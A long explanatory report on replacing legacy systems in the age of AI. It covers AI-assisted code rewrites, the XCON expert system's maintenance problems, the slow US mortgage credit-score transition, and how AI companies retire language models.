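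Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the second rewrite, which replaced the software that runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), he writes that the job "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team moved from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Model use cost about $120,000, and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

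Sumner had converted everything at once, because a gradual port requires temporary code to connect old and new parts. Toub's team wrote that temporary code and replaced one component at a time. It shipped 135 releases during the work, so users never had to switch to the new code all at once. The team made the change in 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). A pull request is a set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code, and these averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of the new code. He also considers GitHub's "one engineer" headline true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built some of the connecting software.

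These accounts come from people with a commercial interest. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and Microsoft owns GitHub. But both products are widely used, and the size and speed of the rewrites are not in serious doubt. Anthropic, as a vendor, also claims more broadly that migrating a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

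Neither rewrite involved COBOL, but as a rough guide, translating 60 million lines at Bun's cost per line would cost about $18 million in model use. SSA pays out that much in benefits about every ten minutes. The estimate leaves out staff and assumes that COBOL is no harder than Zig, but even if it is ten times too low, the cost of translation would no longer be a good reason to keep the old code. The critics of 2025 are out of date on this point, because an AI translation of SSA's code within months is now believable. It is much less clear whether SSA could verify the translation in that time.

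### When nobody knows which behaviour is intended

Unlike many owners of old systems, Sumner and Toub had thorough tests and still had the people who knew the software. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions.

The tests determine what a rewrite preserves. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used AI to port Codex CLI, a coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python. They improved the port by running it on public benchmarks for coding agents. This is a reasonable way to improve a coding agent, but a benchmark only measures whether the agent completes its tasks, so a behaviour that no task requires could disappear without anyone noticing. In a benefits system, losing such a behaviour could deny someone a payment they are entitled to.

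Knowledgeable maintainers matter most when the old and new programs behave differently. Bun's old code, for example, ignored a stray final byte in some text files, while the new code crashed on them. Sumner's team decided that ignoring the byte was right and restored the old behaviour. The decision was easy because the team knew what Bun was for and had the authority to change it.

The same kind of decision is harder for the hypothetical pension program that pays an extra 2% on claims from before July 1983. Congress often applies a new rule only to later claims, so an old rule can stay in the code while anyone it covers is alive. The extra 2% could come from one of those rules, or from a programmer's mistake that thousands of widows now rely on.

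AI can help here too, more than critics usually assume. A model can search statutes, court rulings, staff manuals and old memos in an afternoon, and may find the 1983 amendment that explains the 2%. Payment records for millions of people also give an agency more realistic test cases than Bun had. Naur thought nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, but that claim is harder to defend now that tools can answer questions about an entire codebase. Organisations can probably recover much of the knowledge they regard as lost, because it is still in the code or in stored documents.

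The real reason for a rule may never have been written down, and a model asked to explain the rule may then give a plausible but false reason. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about AI rewrites, concedes that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Some rules also affect so few people that tests can miss them. A rule that applies to 1 in 100,000 of SSA's 70 million beneficiaries affects 700 people, and a test on 100,000 randomly chosen cases would have about a 37% chance of including none of them.

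Even if the model fully explains the code and shows that the 2% was a mistake, the agency's lawyers, and perhaps Congress, would still have to decide whether to stop paying it, whether to ask for the money back, and what to tell people who planned their retirement around it.

The Bun and GitHub rewrites don't show whether AI can replace lost knowledge, because the knowledge was still available for both. Sumner had written the original version of Bun and could compare the two versions line by line. A better trial would be to have AI rewrite a program whose makers have all left and whose tests are poor, then have people who know the law the program implements check the result. Converting the code is also only part of the cost, as Wisconsin's plans for its benefit system show.

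### Code that no person has understood

Some researchers worry about the opposite, that AI is producing legacy systems faster than it removes them. If nobody has ever understood a program, its owner immediately faces the problem that took decades to develop at SSA.

Experiments give this worry some support. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. In randomised experiments, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both studies and reports that leading open-source AI projects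 were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The low comment rate is consistent with what developers like Selsam say about themselves, but it does not prove that reviewers understood less.

The best evidence from a working company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The firm reached the goal in ten months, but the paper attributes only about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI.

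Review did not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Human review became less common and less thorough:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

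Yet code quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or declined slightly, and developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

Supporters of AI coding can take some comfort from this study. Even before the mandate, most changes received no written comment from a human reviewer, so the old process did not guarantee that a reviewer understood the code. Automated review is also useful, and Sumner gives examples of serious memory errors that Claude's reviewers caught before the merge. He and colleagues also mention a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

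The sceptics' best answer is that counting reversals catches only faults that somebody notices soon. The study's measures miss maintainability and many defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong rule in a pension program might not come to light until the people it affects retire. Adopting AI also raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference, and the study ended before the strongest models of late 2026 were available. Still, the firm's oldest code dates from 2012, which is recent by SSA's standards.

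The experiments on learning tested newcomers, whereas Sumner was an expert supervising the port of a program he knew. That difference helps explain why Bun's team can maintain the new version, since Sumner kept the structure of the old code so that anyone who understood the Zig would understand the Rust. But an agency whose experts have left would be handing its new program to newcomers, the group whose understanding suffered in the experiments.

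Whether such code counts as legacy from its first day depends not only on whether anyone has read it but also on whether its owner can change or replace it. If AI tools can change a program safely and rewrite it for $165,000, its owner is much better off than SSA was in 2012, even if no employee can explain it. But the owner then needs access to a capable model, tests good enough to reveal the model's errors, and someone who can judge its explanations. Unlike Bun, a benefits agency must also be able to give a claimant the correct reason for refusing a payment.

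Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. Someone on the team would have to understand each key aspect, but no one person would need to understand them all. A team that failed would have to stop developing that work, and hold back any release that relied on it, until it had fixed the problem. The proposal concerns AI companies' own research, and the researchers know of no published assurance scheme for leading AI developers that includes such a requirement. It has no results yet, and a team might learn to pass the interview without understanding much more. Even so, an agency could adapt the idea without much effort by asking its staff to explain a sample of a new program's decisions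 before retiring the old one, so that it finds gaps in their understanding while it can still consult the old system.

Cheaper rewriting makes a system cheaper to replace, but people still have to decide what the new system should do. An organisation that replaces an AI system should therefore write down which behaviours it wants to keep, and who may decide what to do when the old and new versions differ. It should do this before the work starts, because once a replacement is ready, it will be tempting to accept whatever the new system does.

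## XCON, an expert system that became hard to maintain

The AI system XCON became hard to maintain even though people wrote and could read every rule in it, whereas one worry about AI-written code is that nobody has read it. XCON, originally called R1, was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, began using it in January 1980 to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. It worked well enough for Digital to rely on it for years, but by 1987 it was so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language.

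### Collecting the rules

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most systems it sold were unique. Before a factory could build one, a specialist had to check that the order was complete and decide where each of about 90 components would go. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who built XCON, recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that Digital had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed. He proposed writing down the specialists' knowledge as separate IF-THEN rules.

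The specialists could easily describe the main stages of the work, but they were bad at listing exceptions. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) describes pressing them for anything they had left out and being told he had everything. Then they saw the program's output and asked how it could have done that. Once they saw a mistake, the missing condition usually seemed obvious. Naur thought the same was true of programmers' knowledge.

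The first prototype, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September it had about 750, so handling the exceptions took twice as many rules as the basic task.

### How a rule fires

XCON kept the facts about the current order in a "working memory". A separate program, the interpreter, compared the rules with those facts. An invented rule might be:

IF the current task is filling a cabinet, and a disk drive has no place yet, and the cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the drive in that slot.

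When all three conditions are true, the rule can fire, meaning the interpreter carries out its action. Working memory then shows that the drive has a place and the slot is full. Some rules that matched before no longer do, and others now match. The interpreter picks a matching rule and the cycle repeats. XCON averaged 1,056 firings per order in a sample of 20 orders.

If several rules match, the interpreter fires the more specific one first, meaning a rule that uses all the same facts as another plus at least one more. Developers can therefore add an exception without changing the original rule. For example, if the drive has to go in the bottom slot whenever the order includes a tape unit, a developer writes a second rule with that extra condition.

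A year later Digital starts selling a backup battery that needs the bottom slot. Another developer adds a third rule, which puts the drive in the top slot whenever the order includes the battery. Each exception works when its developer tests it. Then a customer orders a tape unit and a battery. Both exceptions match, and neither is a special case of the other, so the interpreter has to choose between them on a basis that neither developer considered. To prevent this, the second developer would have had to know about the tape rule and think of an order that included both items.

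The number of such combinations grows faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 250 rules make about 31,000 pairs and 6,200 rules make about 19 million. Most of these pairs could never conflict, because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask and only the rules for the current subtask could fire. In 1980 a subtask had about eight rules, which make 28 pairs. McDermott reported that harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask.

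But all the subtasks shared one working memory, so a rule that put a box in a different cabinet could change the length of cable that a later rule had to find. Tests could also miss a bad change. About a third of the rules fired on all 20 sample orders, but another third never fired, so a developer could have broken one of those without affecting any of the results.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in the spring of 1980, using a newer version of the rule language. The new program could do more with about 500 rules, a third fewer than before. They removed about 150 rules by cutting redundancy, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones and simplifying the program's methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a rule base "convoluted", and predicted that XCON would need more than one such rewrite.

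By December XCON had about 850 rules. Only about 100 of the new ones filled gaps that users had reported, and the rest gave the program new abilities. For example, one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July a factory manager complained that it did this. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factories assembled what they could of those while they asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. XCON needed about 50 more rules to configure such orders a second time without the additions. The original rules did what their designers intended, but the designers had misunderstood how the factories worked.

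Digital then extended XCON to more of its computers. The figures for 1982 and 1983 in KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune* come from a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant, who worked on XCON at Digital. The figure for 1987 comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
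| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By late 1983 XCON covered every computer that Digital sold in significant numbers, and its database had grown from 420 component descriptions to about 5,500. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 3,100 a year, or 12 every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found that the system was getting harder to change. The COBOL benefit systems were also hard to change in 2020, but XCON developed this problem when it was less than ten years old.

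### Who maintained it

Digital took over XCON from the university with a group of 12 people, all in place by December 1980. Five maintained the rules, three collected component data, three worked on how the rest of the company used the program, and one managed the group. Those who maintained the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language, so only trained staff could read XCON's rules. McDermott admitted that a rule in the original language looked "only remotely like its English equivalent".

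In December 1980, XCON had one maintainer for every 170 rules. At the same ratio, 6,200 rules would have needed about 36 maintainers. The group also depended on employees outside it who had once configured orders by hand and now checked XCON's output and reported its mistakes.

McDermott thought of XCON as an expert, which would always have more to learn and would always make some mistakes. He worried that some of its supporters at Digital saw it as an ordinary program that developers could one day finish.

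### How accurate it was and what it saved

XCON's measured accuracy depended on who checked it and on which orders. In autumn 1979, six specialists examined its work on 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on most of them, and found 12 mistakes. If each mistake affected a different order, XCON got 76% right, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes were in details that the human configurers did not normally work out. By April 1980, specialists had checked more than 300 further orders and rejected nine, which suggests an accuracy of about 97%.

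The results in wider use were worse. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although Digital had expected XCON to get at least 90% right. About a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from errors in the data that staff had entered. The rest concerned XCON's own rules or component data, so if each report covered one order, XCON was at fault in about 24% of orders. XCON was now in use at all of Digital's US assembly plants, and the average order had become more complex. The earlier tests had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

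Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives XCON's accuracy as 95–98% and says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. At that rate, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders would have been wrong. The page also gives a second-hand estimate that XCON was saving Digital $25 million a year, which may not subtract the cost of the maintenance group. But $25 million would have paid for a large group, so XCON was probably worth its upkeep.

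### The RIME rewrite

Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON easier to maintain. In the old language, developers could leave a rule's purpose implicit in its conditions. RIME required them to state each rule's job, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out or carrying it out. One person could no longer keep track of all the products, so Digital also divided the rules into modules to let maintainers specialise.

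In the cabinet example, this kind of structure would have helped the second developer find the tape rule. RIME could make each change easier, but Digital would still have had thousands to make every year because it kept changing its products.

The evidence that RIME helped is thin. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could not report how it held up over years of changes. One of them, Bachant, had worked on XCON for years, so the assessment was not fully independent. The Middlesex University page says Digital needed an expensive rewrite to restore the system's operation, which suggests that XCON had stopped working properly. Soloway and colleagues are more credible on this point because they wrote at the time and Bachant knew the system firsthand. They report that XCON still performed well and that Digital rewrote it to make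 it easier to change.

*Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 paper by members of Digital's team, reviews a decade of their work. By then XCON was one of several configuration systems at the company. Compaq bought Digital in 1998. It is unclear when XCON went out of use or what replaced it.

### Prompts and agent instructions

Today's language models have no readable rules to edit, so developers generally improve a model by training it as a whole. But organisations that use a model also give it written instructions, including prompts, descriptions of the tools it can call, and lists of exceptions. When the model makes a mistake, the easiest fix is often to add another sentence to these instructions. Sumner did this with Claude's reviewers during the Bun rewrite. That project soon ended, but a benefits office could keep adding sentences for ten years.

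Suppose claimants complain that the office's AI assistant writes too much, so somebody adds "Keep every answer under 100 words" to its prompt. The next year a claimant loses money because the assistant left out a form, so somebody else adds "Always list and explain every document the claimant must send". When a claim requires 14 documents, the assistant may be unable to follow both instructions, which conflict in the same way as the rules for the tape unit and the battery.

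XCON's history suggests that long prompts will become as hard to maintain as its rules did, but this has not been measured. Prompts may be harder to maintain in one respect, because a language model processes the whole prompt together and keeps no record of which instructions it used. XCON's developers could see which rules had fired, which is how McDermott knew that a third of them had gone unused. To find out what one sentence of a prompt does, staff have to remove it and run the same cases again, several times if the answers vary. They may have to repeat this when they change models, since a sentence that corrected the old model's mistakes may make the new one worse. If staff keep instructions because they are afraid to delete them, the prompt accumulates technical debt.

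In other respects, prompts should be easier to maintain. XCON could use only its rules and data, so its developers had to spell out every exception. A language model can apply general knowledge to a case that its instructions don't mention, and may find a sensible compromise when two instructions conflict. AI tools can also search a long prompt for contradictions and draft a shorter version in minutes, while McDermott's team needed about four person-months for the 1980 rewrite. But if nobody recorded the reason for an instruction, the tools can only guess at it, as with old code.

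An AI system needs a funded maintenance team for as long as it is in use. Digital had 12 people working on XCON by the end of its first year, and they had more and more to maintain because the company's products kept changing. An organisation that depends on an AI system should therefore pay its maintainers from the annual running budget, not from a project budget that ends soon after launch.

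## The credit scores that US mortgage lenders could not replace

The credit scores behind a large share of American mortgages are harder to replace than XCON, which Digital could rewrite because it owned both the program and the factories that used it. One company sells the scores, but lenders, insurers and bond investors have built their own rules around them. The housing regulator began trying to modernise the scores in 2014 and approved two better models in 2022. It now aims to retire the old scores in September 2028.

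### What the old and new scores measure

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, typically by 90 days or more within two years. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) designs its scores to use the loan and credit card records kept by three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Lenders judge the risk at a score of 700 by how often earlier borrowers with that score defaulted, because the score itself is not a probability.

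Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee them and sell them to investors as bonds. For nearly 30 years they required scores from a model called Classic FICO, according to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). Its three versions, one for each credit bureau, date from about the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, so their formulas reflect how people borrowed and repaid before the 2008 housing crash. The formulas mainly use a snapshot of each person's credit file, including missed payments, the share of each credit limit in use and the age of the accounts.

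The two newer models are FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company the three bureaus own. Both use rent payments, where the file includes them, and trended data, which shows how balances have changed over time. Suppose two people each owe $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. A year ago, one owed $9,000 and the other owed nothing. Classic FICO treats the two balances alike, but the newer models can consider that one debt is shrinking and the other is growing.

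Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already use trended data and rent payments in their own underwriting software, which recommends whether a loan qualifies. They improved these decisions without waiting for a new credit score, and left the old scoring model in place.

### Repeated delays

The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 required the regulator of the two companies, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for validating credit score models. It left the choice of models to that process. The plans then changed several times:

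| Date | Decision or target |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | FHFA approves both newer models and plans to require both scores on each loan |
| October 2023 | Switch to the new scores and retire Classic FICO in the last quarter of 2025 |
| January 2025 | No date for the switch |
| July 2025 | Let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO |
| April 2026 | Open VantageScore 4.0 to a limited group of lenders |
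| September 2026 | Open VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders |
| November 2026 | Open FICO 10T to all lenders and retire Classic FICO in September 2028 |

Freddie Mac (2026) attributes the January 2025 postponement to feedback from the industry. Before relying on a new score, lenders and investors also wanted to see how well it would have predicted the outcomes of past loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for past loans in July 2024, but they could not do the same for FICO 10T until they had agreed terms with FICO. They reached that agreement in December 2025, more than three years after the model's approval, and released the data in July 2026.

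In July 2025 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 "effective immediately" (National Mortgage News, *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*). But the first lenders had to wait until the following spring because the underwriting systems, delivery systems and prices were not ready. A pilot limited to 50 lenders began on 1 May 2026. Pulte ended it four months later (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

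As of early December 2026, lenders can choose Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, but they must use the same model for everyone on that loan. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) allows only Classic FICO when a person rather than software underwrites the loan. Lenders cannot yet use FICO 10T for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FHFA, which now calls itself U.S. Federal Housing, plans a pilot in December 2027 and a limited rollout in April 2028. It will retire Classic FICO in September 2028, when it opens FICO 10T to all lenders, as Baynes (2026) reported in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*. These target dates may change. VantageScore has already launched version 5.0, according to Finkelstein (2026) in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*.

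Lenders are adopting VantageScore 4.0 quickly. The company says its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). The September figure is hard to reconcile with the figure of more than 9% reported for the pilot that had just ended (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*), though the two may measure different things. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of conventional applications entered in its software in September included a VantageScore. An application can include a FICO score as well, so that figure does not show which score the lender relied on.

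### How one number became hard to replace

A single loan shows how many rules depend on the score. Suppose a borrower with a score of 705 wants to borrow $300,000 to buy a $375,000 home.

The lender first checks whether the loan qualifies. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae required a credit score of at least 620 even for loans that went through its software, and it still sets minimum scores for loans underwritten by hand.

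The score then helps set the price of the loan. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) lists one-off fees by score and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The fee for this loan is 1.375%, or $4,125. With a score of 695, it would be 1.75%, or $5,250. Lenders commonly recover the fee through the borrower's interest rate.

The lender's software then has to send the score to Fannie Mae in a fixed data format. In 2023 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published a new version of the format that might have let lenders report scores from several models, but in April 2026 they had still not settled how. For now, a lender puts a VantageScore where a Classic FICO score would go and adds the code 067 to tell Fannie Mae which model it used. This is a sensible way to start quickly, but it is also technical debt, because any program that ignores the code will mistake a VantageScore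 for a Classic FICO score.

Borrowers with small down payments usually need mortgage insurance. Insurers use the borrower's credit score to set prices, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use it in their rules on how much capital insurers must hold. Those rules are among the things that must change before lenders can use FICO 10T, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026).

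Finally, investors put the score into models that estimate how much they might lose. Freddie Mac's *Purchase and Securitization of VantageScore 4.0 Loans* (2026) says Freddie Mac will disclose which scoring model was used for each loan. That helps only investors who know what a score of 705 means on each model's scale. The rating agency Fitch has asked the industry how it should rate loans with alternative scores, according to Informative Research, a company that sells credit reports.

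Each of these organisations can change its own table, but the same loan passes through all of them. If Fannie Mae adjusts its fees for a new scale and an insurer does not, they will assess the same borrower's risk differently. FHFA could approve a better model in a day, but the old one would remain necessary until the other organisations had changed their tables.

### The same risk at 700 and 715

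Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of borrowers who score 700 on an old model default. On the new model, the borrowers with a 3% risk score 715, and every other score is also 15 points higher. Suppose too that the odds of default double for every 40 points a borrower loses. Fannie Mae's published fees for the $300,000 loan above then give these results:

| Old score | New score | Default risk | Correct fee | Fee if the table stays the same |
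|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 695 | 4.2% | $5,250 | $5,250 |
| 690 | 705 | 3.5% | $5,250 | $4,125 |
| 700 | 715 | 3.0% | $4,125 | $4,125 |
| 710 | 725 | 2.5% | $4,125 | $3,750 |

The borrower who moves from 690 to 705 is no safer but pays $1,125 less, and the borrower who moves from 710 to 725 pays $375 less. Most bands are 20 points wide and everyone moves up 15 points, so about three-quarters of the borrowers in a typical band would pay the next band's lower fee. Fannie Mae would collect less money for the same risk. If it then raised all its fees to make up the difference, borrowers whose band had not changed would pay too much.

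The remedy is to raise every boundary by 15 points, so that the band starting at 700 starts at 715. An eligibility minimum has to rise too, because a minimum of 620 on the new scale would admit people who scored 605 on the old one. In reality the gap between two models varies along the scale and between people, so raising the boundaries corrects prices only on average. Some borrowers should still pay a different fee than before, because a better model has changed the estimate of their risk.

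Fannie Mae made an adjustment of this kind in September 2026. Its matrix of 9 September has separate tables for Classic FICO and VantageScore. The fees are identical, but each VantageScore band is 20 points higher, so a Classic FICO score of 700 to 719 carried the same fees as a VantageScore of 720 to 739. From 1 October, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped the 20 points and applied the Classic FICO table to both scores. Pulte wrote that separate tables made "zero sense".

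The 20 points make sense if the same number represents a different risk on each scale, but the matrix gives no reason for them. If they reflected a real difference in risk, VantageScore borrowers now pay too little under the single table. Those borrowers paid too much under the earlier table if the points were only a margin for caution.

The sums are large enough to influence lenders. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Using the higher score on the $300,000 loan would have saved $1,500 with the 20-point deduction, and now saves $2,625. But Ali Ault, a loan originator, told the same trade magazine that people with long credit histories, Ault included, can score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

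### Evidence on accuracy and access to credit

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac say that both newer models predict default better than Classic FICO, though their playbook does not give the size of the improvement. They guarantee the loans, so they had good reason to test the models carefully before FHFA approved them in 2022.

Outsiders can use the historical scores to compare the models. Prosperity Now, a non-profit organisation, used loan data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for 2013 to 2023 to compare how Classic FICO and VantageScore ranked borrowers. VantageScore hosts the report, *From Scores to Signals*, on its website. Such data cover only loans that the two companies bought when lenders had to use Classic FICO, so they cannot be used to test how well a new model predicts defaults among people who never received such a loan.

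Yet VantageScore's claims about access concern those people. By the seller's figures, VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more adults than either FICO model, and nearly 5 million of them are ready for a mortgage. Even if both numbers are right, only about 15% of the newly scored adults are likely to buy soon. VantageScore also says its model uses 400% more data than older ones. Certified Credit's *FICO vs VantageScore 4.0*, a guide from a company that sells credit reports, points out that the bureaus supply both models from the same files. Much of the extra data must therefore come from using more of each file, such as past balances.

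Getting a credit score can save a borrower money. Fannie Mae charges a loan with no score the same fee as one in the lowest score band, which would be $8,250 on the $300,000 loan. A score of 705 would halve that fee. But Fannie Mae waives these fees for first-time buyers with incomes up to the local median, so many of the people the new models are supposed to help would not have paid them anyway.

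The published savings figures should also be read with caution. Rocket Mortgage's average saving of $1,600 counts only borrowers who saved. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* reports that a Deep Future Analytics study put first-year savings at more than $930 million, but that the study assumed every lender would switch and VantageScore would be much cheaper than FICO. And if a borrower pays a lower fee only because the new scale gives higher scores, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac loses the amount the borrower saves.

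### The case for delay

An old model can be worth keeping because people know its mistakes. Lenders and insurers have watched how borrowers with Classic FICO scores fared through the 2008 crash and the recovery. If the score understates the risk of a certain kind of loan, they have probably noticed and added a fee or held more capital. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes haven't yet caused losses, so people know less about where they are.

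MBA Newslink's *FICO Score 10T*, a FICO-sponsored article, makes part of this argument when it says that lenders need past scores to see how a model would have performed across economic cycles. FICO had an interest in delay, since it sold the only permitted score while lenders waited, but it also wants to sell FICO 10T. The argument is sound in any case. The published scores start with loans from 2013, so they miss the 2008 crash. The worst shock they include is Covid, when many borrowers could pause their payments.

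In four months, the VantageScore pilot could show that lenders' software worked and that loans reached Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the right codes. But hardly any borrowers had time to default, so the pilot provided almost no evidence about how well the score predicted default.

Letting lenders choose between two scores creates another problem, because they can check both and use the higher one. Suppose each score equals the borrower's true score plus an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ points. The higher of the two will then be too high by σ/√π on average. If σ is 20, that is about 11 points, even though each score is accurate on average. Real scores draw on the same files, so their errors are correlated and the effect would be smaller. *Lender choice loan level price adjustments*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, warns that lender choice could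 leave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with more risk in each score band and lower fees, and estimates how much the fees would have to change to compensate.

The rules prevent a lender from mixing models within a loan, but not from comparing the results before choosing a model. FHFA's original plan to require both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T on every loan would have removed that choice. Lenders will still be able to choose between those two scores after Classic FICO is retired in 2028.

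The delay also let FICO raise its prices, because lenders had no alternative. Pulte says FICO raised them by 1,800% after 2020. It now charges $10 for a mortgage score under its main programme for lenders, while Equifax and TransUnion charge about $1 for a VantageScore. A long record also becomes less useful as people borrow in new ways. The need for historical data justified waiting a year or two after 2022, and the danger of flattering scores justified keeping separate prices until there was evidence on how lenders chose. But neither reason explains why the replacement will have taken 14 years.

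As with credit scores, people come to rely on an AI model's outputs, so the model's owner must plan any replacement with them. A bank or agency that uses an AI model's risk scores should keep a list of everyone who has built a threshold, price or rule on them. Before switching, it should give those users old and new scores for the same past cases and enough time to adjust. They may need much longer than the notice an AI company gives before it retires a language model.

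## How AI companies retire language models

AI companies usually give customers a few months' notice at most before retiring a model, whereas the mortgage regulator gave lenders almost two years' notice of the end of Classic FICO. A company such as OpenAI runs its language models on its own computers, and customers' programs send requests to them through an API (application programming interface). The company can therefore withdraw a model from all its customers on the same day, and they cannot keep using it even if it still works well for them. Owners of legacy systems have the opposite problem, because they struggle to stop using old software.

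### How long a model lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised versions. It may withdraw previews with as little as two weeks' notice, and may retire any model sooner than promised if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model. Google tells its cloud customers that it will announce a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and will block new access a month before the model retires.

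The table shows how these policies have worked for seven models available through an API. Where a company gives no separate release date, the table uses the date in the model's name.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn or due to end | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
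| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

Most of these models last between 12 and 17 months. The eleven US federal systems on GAO's list average about 41 years. An agency that ran a service for 41 years on models lasting 15 months each would need 33 of them.

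OpenAI gave half the notice for GPT-4o that it promises for generally available models, and its page does not explain the difference. Anthropic has kept its promise but now gives little more than the minimum notice. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it set in 2026.

Google's notice periods are the hardest to predict. On 18 September 2026, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated two of them 45 days later, according to the Google announcements collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A model can also last longer on one Google service than on another. Google shut down text-embedding-004 on its Gemini API in January 2026 but plans to keep it on Google Cloud until April 2027.

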